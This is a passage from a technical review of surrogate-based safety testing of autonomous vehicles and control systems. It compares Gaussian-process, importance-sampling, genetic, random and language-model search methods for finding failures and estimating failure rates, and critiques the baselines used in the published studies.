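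The true failure probability was known for those problems. One had a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, and the estimate was 0.7% off after 999 tests. With the same Gaussian process but Latin hypercube tests, the error was 45%, even though the surrogate classified 99.2% of the space correctly. Such an accurate surrogate can evidently still give a poor failure probability, because a small area near the boundary may hold much of the operational probability of failure. The full method's advantage was much smaller on a problem with three smooth failure regions, where its error was 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for tests on a plain grid.

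Moss and colleagues also tried every combination of the three acquisition functions on a problem with two square failure regions, one more likely than the other. They gave each combination 90 tests and repeated each search five times.

| Acquisition functions | Error in failure probability | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 93.7% | 41% |
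| Failure region sampling | 21.7% | 71% |
| Exploration and boundary | 18.5% | 19% |
| Boundary and failure region | 24.8% | 44% |
| Exploration and failure region | 10.1% | 32% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

Boundary refinement did badly by itself because it kept testing around one failure region and missed the other. The full method had an error of 3.6% and exploration alone had 4.4%, but five repetitions are too few to tell whether using all three functions improves the estimate. Adding only one of the other functions to exploration made the estimate worse, probably because the functions share a fixed number of tests. The full method was much better than exploration alone at finding failures. About seven times as many of its tests failed, and the most likely failure it found was eight times as probable in operation.

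### Where the estimate can go wrong

The final sum uses predictions, so errors in the surrogate affect the estimate. With the illustrative logits above, a scenario whose only nearby test is a pass, with a correlation of 0.1, has a predicted logit of −0.46, which means a failure probability of 39%. The sum rounds this down to zero because it is below one half. An unexplored region next to a few passes can therefore contribute nothing to the estimate. Adding up the probabilities without rounding would instead overestimate the failure rate, because the prior mean gives every untested scenario a 50% chance of failure.

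If 2% of real cut-ins have gaps between 14 and 16 metres and the braking fault around 15 metres makes the car fail in all of them, the true failure probability is at least 2%. A surrogate fitted only to the passes at 10 and 20 metres estimates it as zero.

The runway estimate also has no confidence interval. Moss and colleagues give a variance formula for systems with random results, but the runway estimate is a sum over a grid, so it has no sampling error to measure. A tester could draw many functions from the Gaussian process and calculate a failure probability from each, but the spread of those probabilities would be meaningful only if the kernel suited the system.

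A grid with 500 values for each of five parameters would have 31 trillion points. Random draws from p can replace the grid, and about a million surrogate predictions would then be enough to estimate a failure probability of 0.0001. Fitting an accurate surrogate to many parameters is the harder problem.

Finally, the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed operational distribution. Suppose the detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees and nowhere else. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the failure probability would be 0.13%. With 0.6 degrees, it would be 0.62%, nearly five times as high, with the same test results. Moss and colleagues warn about this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights.

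### Earlier methods from reliability engineering

Structural engineers have long had to estimate small failure probabilities from slow simulations, and *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025) reviews their methods. The first-order reliability method finds the most probable failure and replaces the failure boundary there with a flat surface. If the parameters are independent and normal, and the nearest failure is 3 standard deviations from the average scenario, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The second-order version uses a curved surface. Both methods rely on the single most probable failure, so they can miss other failure regions, and Booth and Renganathan consider them too restrictive for complex systems.

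AK-MCS, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011, combines kriging with Monte Carlo sampling. It draws a large sample from the operational distribution, runs the simulator on a small part of it, and uses the surrogate to classify the rest as passes or failures. It next simulates the sampled scenario with the smallest |μ(x) − γ|/σ(x), whose label is least certain. It estimates the failure probability as the share of the sample labelled as failures.

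A related method, AK-SS, uses subset simulation for very rare failures. It starts with a threshold that many scenarios cross and tightens it in steps. If one in ten scenarios crosses the first threshold, and one in ten of those crosses the next, six such steps reach a probability of one in a million.

If every test is chosen from the operational sample, the first surrogate has almost no information about failures, because nearly all of the sampled scenarios are ordinary and safe. Booth and Renganathan tried a method of this kind on their own problems and could not get reasonable estimates, because the later tests never made up for the poor first surrogate.

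### A design that ends with simulator runs

Booth and Renganathan instead divide the simulation budget into two stages.

1. Draw a large sample from the operational distribution and set it aside.
2. Search for the failure boundary across the whole parameter space, including places where operational scenarios are rare.
3. After every ten runs, use the surrogate to label the whole sample and calculate the share of failures.
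4. End the first stage when two successive changes in this share are smaller than √(P(1 − P)/M), where M is the sample size. This is the error that random sampling would cause even with a perfect surrogate. The search must also have found a minimum number of failures, normally ten.
5. Spend the remaining runs on the sampled scenarios whose labels are least certain.
6. Refit the surrogate and calculate the share again, with simulator results where they exist and surrogate labels elsewhere.

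The boundary search is stopped early because it soon stops improving the estimate. On a two-parameter function with a budget of 150 runs, the estimate levelled off after about 100.

The researchers tested the design on four artificial functions with two to six parameters, failure probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.0004, and budgets of 150 to 600 runs. They repeated each test 30 times. The design was more accurate than spending the whole budget on the boundary, except on the two-parameter function, where the two were about equally accurate.

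They then simulated air flowing around an aircraft wing section. The simulation had seven parameters and took nearly half an hour per run. A run counted as a failure if the wing section produced too little lift for the amount of drag. Two searches of 500 runs each, both using deep Gaussian processes, estimated the failure probability at 0.000337 and 0.000343. Random sampling would need about 290,000 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10%, which would take nearly 17 years on one machine. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both searches used the same kind of surrogate, so they could have missed the same failures.

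The second-stage runs correct mistakes near a boundary the surrogate has already found, but they don't protect against a region it missed. In the cut-in example, the squared-exponential surrogate gave a 15-metre gap a 5 in a billion chance of failure, so that gap would be among the last scenarios chosen for checking. The method also assumes that one run settles whether a scenario passes, which isn't true of a noisy simulator.

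Importance sampling with new simulator runs can find a missed region if the proposal gives every scenario some chance of selection, but the estimate is less precise. In the same experiments, Booth and Renganathan fitted a proposal to the surrogate's predicted failures and drew the remaining runs from it. The estimates were about right on average but varied more than those of any other method.

They also repeat an older objection to importance sampling, that the estimate depends on q even when the tests and results are identical. In the example with 200 tests, suppose the tester had given short gaps a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5 and drawn the same scenarios. Each failure would then have a weight of 0.025, and the estimate would be 0.25% instead of 0.2%.

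### Adaptive scenario libraries

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses importance sampling to estimate how often an automated car would come within 1 metre of a car cutting in. The 3,420 scenarios form a grid over two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed between the cars. The operational distribution comes from cut-ins recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *Accelerated Training for Connected and Automated Vehicles Based on Adaptive Evaluation Method* (Liu and Feng, 2020) describes how the team selected these cut-ins from a database of 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 vehicles. The result is therefore a failure rate per cut-in for Ann Arbor's traffic.

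The method starts with a standard model of human car-following, which predicts which cut-ins end in an accident. Multiplying this prediction by each scenario's operational probability gives the scenario's criticality, and the 342 most critical scenarios form the first library. The tested car will not behave exactly like the standard model, so a Gaussian process learns the difference between the two. The method then picks each new test mainly by how much that difference is likely to add to the variance of the final estimate.

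An ordinary Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel modelled the difference poorly, because the difference changes abruptly where one car crashes and the other doesn't. Feng and colleagues therefore first classify scenarios by whether the guess was right, then fit a separate Gaussian process to each class. In the last stage, the tester draws 90% of the tests from the updated library, in proportion to their criticality, and 10% evenly from all other scenarios.

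The search used 50 initial tests and 50 adaptive ones, and the final estimate needed another 21. To reach the same precision, the first library would have needed 2,090 tests, and sampling from natural driving would have needed 190,000. Over 100 repetitions, the adaptive method needed 121 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 18.

The comparison with natural driving overstates the reduction in tests. If each scenario always gives the same result, as seems to be the case here, running all 3,420 once would give the exact accident rate. Compared with that, the method reduces the number of tests by a factor of 28, rather than the 1,570 reported against natural driving. On average, only two of the 21 final tests fall outside the library, so if the library had missed a group of failures, those two would probably not reveal it, and the calculated precision would look just as good. In this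 case, though, all the methods converged to the same accident rate. Feng and colleagues leave scenarios with many parameters to later work.

### BAMS at Waymo

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues tested a similar idea, called BAMS, on real driving data from the self-driving company Waymo in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. Their scenarios were 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, and the parameters were 12 numbers that a neural network used to summarise the start of each recording. The data set includes 32 simulated continuations of every recording. The team took the minimum time to collision in each continuation and used the 25th percentile of the 32 values as the metric. They set the failure threshold at 0.43 seconds so that exactly 1% of recordings counted as failures.

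BAMS can also use a less accurate test, which simulates only 5 continuations and takes 5/32 as much computation. One Gaussian process models the full test, and another models the difference between the two tests. The acquisition function uses the average of π(x)(1 − π(x)) over all recordings, which is an upper bound on the variance of the surrogate's failure rate. BAMS runs the test expected to reduce this average most per unit of computation.

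The search had a budget equal to 50 full tests, 20 of them random. The team then drew about 2,250 recordings for full tests, using the surrogate's failure probabilities as the proposal distribution. Because this step uses real simulator results, a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

| Method | Share of failures found | Relative standard error of the failure rate |
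|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 37% |
| Importance sampling with difficulty scores | 5.1% | 23% |
| Gaussian process, random tests | 36.8% | 24% |
| Gaussian process, chosen tests | 38.8% | 10% |
| Gaussian process, random tests, full and cheap | 46.0% | 12% |
| BAMS | 51.1% | 9% |

The paper mainly claims that BAMS finds ten times as many issues as the first two methods. Most of that gain comes from using a surrogate. A Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen tests already finds nearly eight times as many failures as Monte Carlo, and choosing the tests adaptively raises the share only from 36.8% to 38.8%, or from 46.0% to 51.1% when tests that need less computation are included. Adaptive choice appears to help more with estimating the failure rate, cutting the error from 24% to 10% when every test is a full one.

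Sinha and colleagues also report that BAMS has a variance 15 times smaller than Monte Carlo's, but their Monte Carlo baseline looks too weak. Its relative standard error is 37%, whereas plain random sampling of 2,250 recordings with a 1% failure rate should give about 21%. The baseline assigned random scores to the recordings and sampled by score, which probably added noise. Compared with plain random sampling, the variance of BAMS would be about five times smaller.

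Failures at a rate of 1% are also far more common than crashes. Even so, the 20 random tests at the start contain only 0.2 failures on average, so the surrogate has to learn mostly from how close the other runs came to failing. The method therefore needs a metric such as time to collision. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of limited use when the simulator returns only a pass or a fail.

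## Does the search find failures with fewer tests than simpler methods?

As with BAMS, the gain from Bayesian optimisation depends heavily on the baseline, so claims about how quickly a search finds failures need a comparison with plain random sampling.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should get the same number of simulator runs, including seed tests. Any comparison should include random sampling because it takes almost no effort to set up. A Sobol sequence or a Latin hypercube is usually harder to beat, since evenly spread tests leave fewer gaps. If Bayesian optimisation beats random sampling but not a Sobol sequence, the gain probably came from spreading out the tests, and the tester could drop the surrogate.

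Researchers also need to repeat each search many times, because luck has a large effect on when a search first finds a failure. If 4% of scenarios fail, random sampling takes 25 tests on average to find one, with a standard deviation of almost 25. The average of ten searches has a standard error of about 8, so ten repetitions can't reliably distinguish a method that needs 25 tests on average from one that needs 18.

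The comparison also depends on whether researchers count distinct failures or all failing tests. If the car crashes at gaps of 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2 metres, the tester has three failing tests but has probably found only one fault.

### A motion planner and two full grids

Awasthi and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with their full grids of 1,331 tests for three parameters and 19,800 for six. A clustering program sorted the failures on each grid into two types, off-road runs and planning failures. The search stopped once it had found at least one failure of each type or, in the three-parameter case, after 150 tests.

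The experiment covered four settings with three parameters, and each was run ten times, starting from 15 Latin hypercube tests. Each setting combined one of two acquisition functions with one of two metrics. The continuous metric was the car's largest sideways displacement, and a value above 3.5 metres meant the car had left the road. The discrete metric was a status code that showed whether the planner had found a plan.

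| Acquisition function | Metric | Runs that missed a failure type |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Discrete | 0 of 10 |
| Thompson sampling | Continuous | 0 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Discrete | 2 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Continuous | 5 of 10 |

Probability of improvement missed a type in 7 of its 20 runs, and Thompson sampling in none. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The difference between 5 misses and 2 is much weaker evidence about the metrics, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

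For six parameters, the team used Thompson sampling with 30 seed tests. When the surrogate learned only from sideways displacement, one of the ten runs needed 472 tests to find a planning failure. The metric is a likely reason. A planning failure produces no trajectory, so the program recorded the car's starting position, 1.75 metres, as its largest displacement. The surrogate would have treated these failures as some of the safest results and steered the search away from them.

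The team then alternated between the two metrics from one test to the next, starting from the same seeds. This reduced the mean, median and spread of the number of tests needed to find a planning failure. Awasthi and colleagues credit the discrete metric with making the search explore more widely. Until the search finds its first planning failure, every test has the same value on this metric, so the results give the surrogate no basis for favouring any one area.

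### How random sampling would have done on the same grids

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method needs up to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid, but they ran the whole grid, while the search could stop after finding one failure of each type. They didn't run a random search with the same stopping rule or calculate how one would have performed, although their cluster sizes are enough for that calculation.

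Let p and q be the shares of the grid that end in each type of failure. The first failure of either type takes 1/(p + q) random tests on average. With probability p/(p + q) it is of the type with share p, and finding the other type takes another 1/q tests. Otherwise, finding the remaining type takes another 1/p tests. Adding these up gives

Expected tests = 1/p + 1/q − 1/(p + q)

| | Three parameters | Six parameters |
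|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,331 | 19,800 |
| Planning failures | 52 (3.9%) | 720 (3.6%) |
| Off-road failures | 56 (4.2%) | 6,174 (31.2%) |
| Random tests to find both types, on average | 37 | 28 |
| Grid size divided by random tests | 36 | 711 |

Random sampling would therefore also need more than 100 times fewer tests than the six-parameter grid. The reported gain comes from the stopping rule and the high failure rate, so it is not evidence that the surrogate helped. In the three-parameter case, the median number of tests to find each type was below 100, so the search may have been faster or slower than random sampling, which needed 37.

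The calculation also weakens the claim that the method scales well. Awasthi and colleagues found the search about as efficient with six parameters as with three, but random sampling would have become slightly faster with six, because icy roads and gales made off-road failures seven times as common. About two-thirds of random sets of 30 scenarios would contain both types of failure. If the Latin hypercube seeds contained both about as often, many of the six-parameter searches would have finished before the surrogate chose a test.

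In the worst cases, the search did much worse than random sampling. With a limit of 150 tests in the three-parameter space, random sampling would miss a failure type about 0.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a search using probability of improvement and the continuous metric. A random search of the six-parameter grid would find no planning failure in 471 tests about once in 38 million attempts. A surrogate can make a search worse than random sampling when its metric scores a real failure as safe.

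### Genetic and random search on the same cut-in

Xing, Wu and colleagues (2021) included random search in *Automatic Testing Method Based on Optimization Algorithms*. They worked at Tongji University in Shanghai and tested their own planning software on an industrial computer connected to a driving simulator. In their cut-in scenario, a slow car from the next lane moves in front of the tested car, which is following another vehicle. They varied six parameters, including the speeds of the other two cars and the distance at which the lane change begins.

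One study compared Bayesian optimisation with a genetic algorithm, which needs no surrogate. The genetic algorithm started with 10 scenarios. In each of 40 generations, it favoured the more dangerous scenarios as parents, mixed their parameter values and made small random changes. The Bayesian search used a Matérn 5/2 kernel and expected improvement. The study ran each method four times, with 400 tests per run. A test counted as a near-collision if its minimum time to collision was between 0.2 and 1 second, and as a collision if it was lower.

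| Average over four runs | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with the first near-collision | 24.5 | 95.25 | 197 |
| Near-collisions | 43.25 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

Bayesian optimisation found 3.4 times as many near-collisions as random search, but the genetic algorithm found five times as many as Bayesian optimisation. When critical scenarios were defined more loosely, as those with a minimum time to collision of at most 3 seconds, the genetic algorithm found 3.3 times as many as random search, and Bayesian optimisation found 2.5 times as many. The paper's abstract swaps these two ratios, but the genetic algorithm found more according to both the body and the conclusion.

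Xing and colleagues compared the 37 most dangerous tests from each method and found that several of the genetic algorithm's tests were identical. They measured diversity by adding up the distances between neighbouring scenarios, and the total was 31 times larger for Bayesian optimisation. This measure is rough, and they didn't count the distinct failures each method found. A developer fixing faults might still learn more from 8 varied near-collisions than from 43 similar ones.

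Two features of the experiment may have worsened the Bayesian search's results. Messages between the simulator and the computer were sometimes late or lost, so the same scenario could give different results, and neither optimiser settled on a stable worst case. Some runs were also invalid, for example because the other car merged behind the tested car, and the two methods treated these runs differently. The genetic algorithm received a penalty for them, which steered it away from similar scenarios, but the Bayesian search received no value. Its surrogate could therefore have stayed uncertain about those scenarios, and the search could have kept testing them.

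### Excluding a failure and searching again

A tester can also force a Bayesian search to look for different failures. Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues do this in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* by excluding the area around each failure once the search has found it. In their test, a car approaches a pedestrian hidden behind parked cars. The four parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, and how hard the car brakes. The metric is −5 in a collision and zero at the edge of a five-metre safety zone.

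1. Use Bayesian optimisation to find the lowest value in the current region.
2. Search in both directions along each parameter for the nearest point where the metric is zero. To do this, minimise the square of the metric, which is 25 in a collision and zero at the edge of the safety zone.
3. Use these points as the sides of a box around the failure, and exclude the box.
4. Divide the remaining space into new regions and search each in the same way.
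5. Stop when no regions remain.

One collision occurred with the car at 58.06 km/h and the pedestrian at 17.82 km/h. With the other parameters fixed, the failure region ran from pedestrian speeds of 15.69 to 19.83 km/h, so the search excluded that range in that part of the parameter space.

The method can use many tests. With four parameters, the box around each failure has eight sides to locate, and excluding the box creates up to eight new regions. The method must then search each region separately, even if it contains no failures. A box also fits a diagonal failure region badly, so any part of the region left outside the box looks like a new failure.

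Gangopadhyay and colleagues list five failing tests that may belong to one diagonal failure region. The car's speed ranges from 42 to 60 km/h, and the pedestrian's speed is always between 27% and 33% of the car's. This makes physical sense, since a faster car reaches the crossing point sooner and will hit only a faster pedestrian. They didn't compare the method with random or genetic search, so the results don't show whether the extra searching is worthwhile.

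### Control systems and the share of failing tests

Engineers have used falsification on control systems for longer than on complete driving software, and they often share benchmark models. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) compared ordinary Bayesian optimisation, its own hybrid method and an evolutionary method called CMA-ES on five control tasks.

CMA-ES samples a batch of scenarios from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution to fit the most dangerous ones. BEACON uses this idea to choose the region for a Bayesian search. After every 20 tests, it draws a box around the average of the five most dangerous, one standard deviation wide in each direction. The next 20 tests come from a Gaussian process search inside that box. If two boxes bring no improvement, the search moves to an unexplored part of the space.

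The table gives the average share of tests that violated a requirement. Each Bayesian search ran 150 times at each budget.

| Task | BEACON, 100 tests | Ordinary search, 100 tests | BEACON, 500 tests | Ordinary search, 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 75.3% | 52.3% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Automatic transmission | 75.2% | 52.5% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Levitating magnet | 84.7% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 75.1% |
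| F-16 ground avoidance | 89.9% | 77.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Engine air-fuel ratio | 15.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

BEACON did clearly better on four of the tasks with 100 tests, but its lead was less consistent with 500. An ordinary Bayesian search would score very well on this measure if it found one failure early and kept testing near it, even though a developer would learn little from the later tests. Yancosek and Baheri did not count distinct failures or include random sampling in the comparison.

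The air-fuel results show why a random baseline is needed. Both Bayesian methods had violation rates between 15.0% and 15.6% at every budget from 100 to 500 tests, and CMA-ES reached only 16.9%. If the searches had learned where the failures were, the rate should have risen with more tests. A simple explanation is that about 15% of all scenarios in this task fail and none of the methods did much better than chance.

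Yancosek and Baheri also report that BEACON performed nearly as well as CMA-ES with far fewer simulations. CMA-ES had no budget limit and used between 1,157 and 14,363 simulations per task. Comparing BEACON with CMA-ES's violation rate after 500 simulations would have been fairer, because CMA-ES may have found plenty of failures by then.

### A competition with random sampling as an entrant

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check control systems, includes random sampling in its falsification category. Each tool runs ten times on every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers record how many runs found a violation and how many simulations the successful runs needed.

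Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare the 2025 results with those of their own falsifier, which uses a language model. Random sampling found a failure in all ten runs for 12 of the 21 requirements they compare. The average number of simulations it needed ranged from 4 to 251 across those 12. For six other requirements, it found no failures in 15,000 simulations.

The table shows six of the 21 requirements. Each figure is the average number of simulations over the successful runs. All ten runs succeeded unless the table gives a different number.

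| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 tool | Language model, at most 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed (AT1) | No successes | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Engine speed (AT2) | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 923.0, 1 run | 8.7 | No successes |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0, 1 run |
| Chasing cars (CC5) | 28.5 | 31.4 | 17.1 |
| Steam condenser (SC) | No successes | 45.1 | No successes |

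A tool called FReaK was the best 2025 entrant on 20 of the 21 requirements. It learns an approximate linear model of how the system changes over time, then calculates which input should violate the requirement by the largest margin. Part of its lead probably comes from learning from the whole trajectory of each simulation, whereas a Gaussian process fitted to robustness uses only one number per simulation.

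The competition's Bayesian optimisation entry was not the best tool on any of the 21 requirements. It tries to violate all of a model's requirements together and uses the connections between them, which may be a disadvantage when tools are ranked on one requirement at a time. On CC5, even the best 2025 tool needed slightly more simulations than random sampling, although the difference is too small to mean much with ten runs.

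In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) argue that testers using Bayesian falsifiers often choose the surrogate's assumptions for ease of computation, without real knowledge of the system, and that bad choices can slow the search, especially when a requirement has many parts. Genetic algorithms can work with any objective function and may also accept discrete parameters, such as a choice between a car and a lorry.

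### A language model as the search method

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a falsifier that gives a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten tests. Each result includes the system's outputs over time and the moment it came closest to violating the requirement. The model proposes one new test, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.

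The method ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, the first test violated the requirement in every run. A purely numerical search could hardly match that, because it has no information before its first result, while the model can use the meaning of the words in the prompt. For the requirement that the car's speed stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds, the model proposed full throttle and no braking.

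In a separate experiment on that speed requirement, a smaller language model needed far fewer simulations when the prompt described the problem in words. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average, and one run in ten failed. After the researchers added the requirement and the names of the signals, every run succeeded, in 1.4 simulations on average.

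The gain therefore comes mostly from prior knowledge of cars, which an engineer also has. Anyone asked to make a car go too fast would try full throttle, but random sampling never held full throttle for long enough. A tester could give a Gaussian process search some of this knowledge by adding a few expert guesses to the seed tests. None of the tools in this comparison received such guesses, so the results don't show that language models are better at optimisation.

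The language model did badly where common sense gave little help. It failed completely on four requirements, including two about gear changes, for which robustness stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5. On the NN requirement, it succeeded once in ten runs, while random sampling always succeeded. The researchers limited it to 100 tests per run to save money, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, so it might have succeeded more often with 1,500.

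The main version of the language model took 82 seconds per test on the car benchmark, so with a one-minute simulator each test would take 142 seconds. If the model were equally slow on CC5, its 17.1 tests would take about 40 minutes, while random sampling's 28.5 tests would take less than 29 minutes. If each simulation took an hour, the language model would finish sooner than random sampling.

### Screening on a cheaper simulator

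Another way to save time is to run some of the tests on a simpler simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, connect two simulators with the model

f_high(x) = η f_low(x) + g(x)

Here f_high(x) and f_low(x) are the robustness of scenario x on the high-fidelity simulator and on the low-fidelity one, which takes less compute. The program estimates the constant η from the data, and a separate Gaussian process g models the remaining difference. For each test, the program chooses the combination of scenario and simulator that should give the most information per unit of compute about where the worst scenario lies.

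The experiments used three small control tasks, with 25 to 35 tests per search and 15 random seeds. The low-fidelity simulator was a copy of the high-fidelity one with noisy or rounded values. The method used about 10% to 24% fewer high-fidelity runs than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The table shows the average of the worst robustness each method found, where lower means a more serious violation.

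| Task | Parameters | Random search | Ordinary Bayesian search | Two simulators, noisy copy | Two simulators, rounded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 7 | −0.098 | −0.099 | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 5 | −0.042 | −0.051 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | −0.291 | −0.551 | −0.362 | −0.492 |

Ordinary Bayesian search hardly improved on random search in the pole task, but it found violations nearly twice as severe in the lander task. Using two simulators found slightly more severe failures in the first two tasks and clearly milder ones in the lander task.

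The savings are partly hypothetical. Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that the original simulator takes five times as long to run as a version with rounded values, so moving 20% of the tests to the rounded version would save 16% of the total time. But rounding a simulator's values doesn't make it five times faster. The evidence from BAMS is more convincing, because its low-fidelity test did need less computation and helped it find more failures on the same budget.

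A fast simulator can also mislead the search if it leaves out the faulty component. Suppose it replaces the tested car's braking software with a simple formula. The fault at a gap of 15 metres would then not exist in the fast simulator, and passing results at that gap would raise the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the gap is safe. A fast simulator should therefore keep the software under test and simplify something else, such as the graphics or the number of repeated runs.

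### When the Gaussian process is worth the trouble

How common failures are matters most. The table shows how random sampling performs at different failure rates.

| Share of scenarios that fail | Random tests to the first failure, on average | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 4% | 25 | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |

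A surrogate can do little to help when the failure rate is 4%. The rule of ten seed tests per parameter would require 60 seeds for six parameters, more than the 25 tests that random sampling needs on average. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a surrogate is useful in a search limited to 100 slow simulations, provided that the metric falls gradually as scenarios get closer to failure.

The time needed to choose each test also counts. Suppose Bayesian optimisation needs b tests and random sampling needs r. If a simulation takes time t and choosing a test takes time c, Bayesian optimisation finishes first when

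c/t < r/b − 1

In the cut-in experiment by Xing and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation took 95 tests to find the first near-collision and random search took 197. Bayesian optimisation would therefore finish first if choosing each test took less than about 1.07 times as long as running it, or about 64 seconds for a one-minute simulation. Fitting a Gaussian process to a few hundred results usually takes a few seconds, so the surrogate would be worthwhile here. However, random search can use a second machine with no loss of efficiency, which would cancel most of the advantage unless the Bayesian search also ran tests in parallel.

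The genetic algorithm reached its first near-collision after only 25 tests in the same experiment, so a tester who needs one failure has good reason to try a genetic algorithm first. A Gaussian process is more useful when the tester also wants a map of the failing space or a failure rate. In the GUARD experiments, for example, the fitted surrogate found more than twice as much of the failing space as a grid of about the same size.

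A tester who doesn't know how common failures are can start with about 60 evenly spread tests. If several fail, running more tests of the same kind will probably find other failures, with no need for a surrogate. If none fail, probably fewer than 5% of scenarios are failures, and the tester can use the 60 results to start a Bayesian search.

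## What happens when a scenario has many parameters?

Most of the driving and aviation studies described so far used two to six parameters, but realistic traffic can need many more. Five other cars, each with a starting position, a speed, a moment to change lanes and a sideways speed, require 20 parameters. Winkelmann and colleagues also used 20 in the parking scenario where their surrogates predicted serious crashes poorly.

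Since 2024, several papers have reported good results using ordinary Bayesian optimisation with hundreds or even thousands of parameters. Until recently, most researchers believed that it stopped working at about 20. The goal in these papers' test problems is to find a single good point, but a safety tester may need to find every failure region.

### Small regions and distant tests

Suppose a system fails when every parameter lies within a certain 30% of its range. With two parameters, the failure region fills 0.3² = 9% of the space. With six, it fills 0.3⁶ = 0.07%, and random sampling needs about 1,400 tests on average to hit it.

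Tests also get further apart as the number of parameters grows. If the tester rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, two random values of one parameter have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so two random scenarios with d parameters have a mean squared distance of d/6. With the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is exp(−½ × (d/6) / 0.5²) = exp(−d/3).

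| Parameters | Random tests to hit the 30% region, on average | Correlation at the typical distance | Scenarios within 5% of the end of some range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.51 | 19% |
| 6 | 1,372 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 12 | 1.9 million | 0.02 | 72% |
| 20 | 29 billion | 0.001 | 88% |

One test at the typical distance from a scenario reduces the surrogate's standard deviation at that scenario by 14% when scenarios have two parameters, by 0.9% when they have six, and by less than 0.0001% when they have 20.

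The last column matters for any rule that tests wherever the standard deviation is largest, as GUARD does in its exploratory phase. Such a rule tends to choose the corners of the space, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. Five parameters give 32 corners, but 20 give more than a million, so a few hundred exploratory tests could all be at corners and leave the interior untested.

Extra parameters do not always shrink the failure region. If a failure depends on only two of the 20 parameters, the region still fills 9% of the space, and random sampling still finds it in about 11 tests. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5 for every parameter would do worse, because the 18 irrelevant parameters make two tests in the same failure region look unrelated. It would first have to learn that those parameters don't matter.

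Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, calculated how many tests a surrogate needs before its predictions become useful. They used the maximal information gain, the most that n tests could reveal about the function if the model is right:

γₙ = max ½ log|I + K/σ²|

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the n tests, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and the maximum is over all possible sets of n tests. The gain is largest when the results are uncorrelated, because then no test gives any information about another. With 18 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, the gain became visibly smaller than that of uncorrelated results only after about 3,000 tests. With 24 parameters, the difference was still not visible after 5,000 tests. When results are this close to uncorrelated, the surrogate returns to its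 prior almost everywhere between the tests.

### Too many length scales to fit

If a scenario has 20 parameters and the surrogate uses a separate length scale for each, it must learn all 20 from the same tests. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) explains why a few tests can't determine them all. With the usual kernels, the likelihood depends on the length scales only through the scaled distances between pairs of tests. Ten tests form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters there is always a way to change the length scales without changing the likelihood.

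The same thing can happen in the two-parameter cut-in. Suppose that tests A and B differ by 30% of the range in both the gap and the closing speed. If the length scale is 0.2 for the gap and 1 for the closing speed, the two results have a correlation of 0.31. Swapping the length scales gives the same correlation, so the two results fit both choices equally well. But the choices give different predictions for an untested cut-in with A's closing speed and B's gap. With the original length scales, its correlation is 0.96 with B and 0.32 with A, so the surrogate predicts roughly B's result. With the length scales swapped, it predicts roughly A's. If A passed and B crashed, these predictions are nearly opposite.

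A prior on the length scales lets the fit settle on values, but those values then come from the prior instead of the tests. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a surrogate to artificial functions with 50 parameters and a true length scale of 1. With a prior that was then the default in BoTorch, a widely used software library, the fitted length scale stayed near the prior's most probable value, 1/3, even after 1,000 tests.

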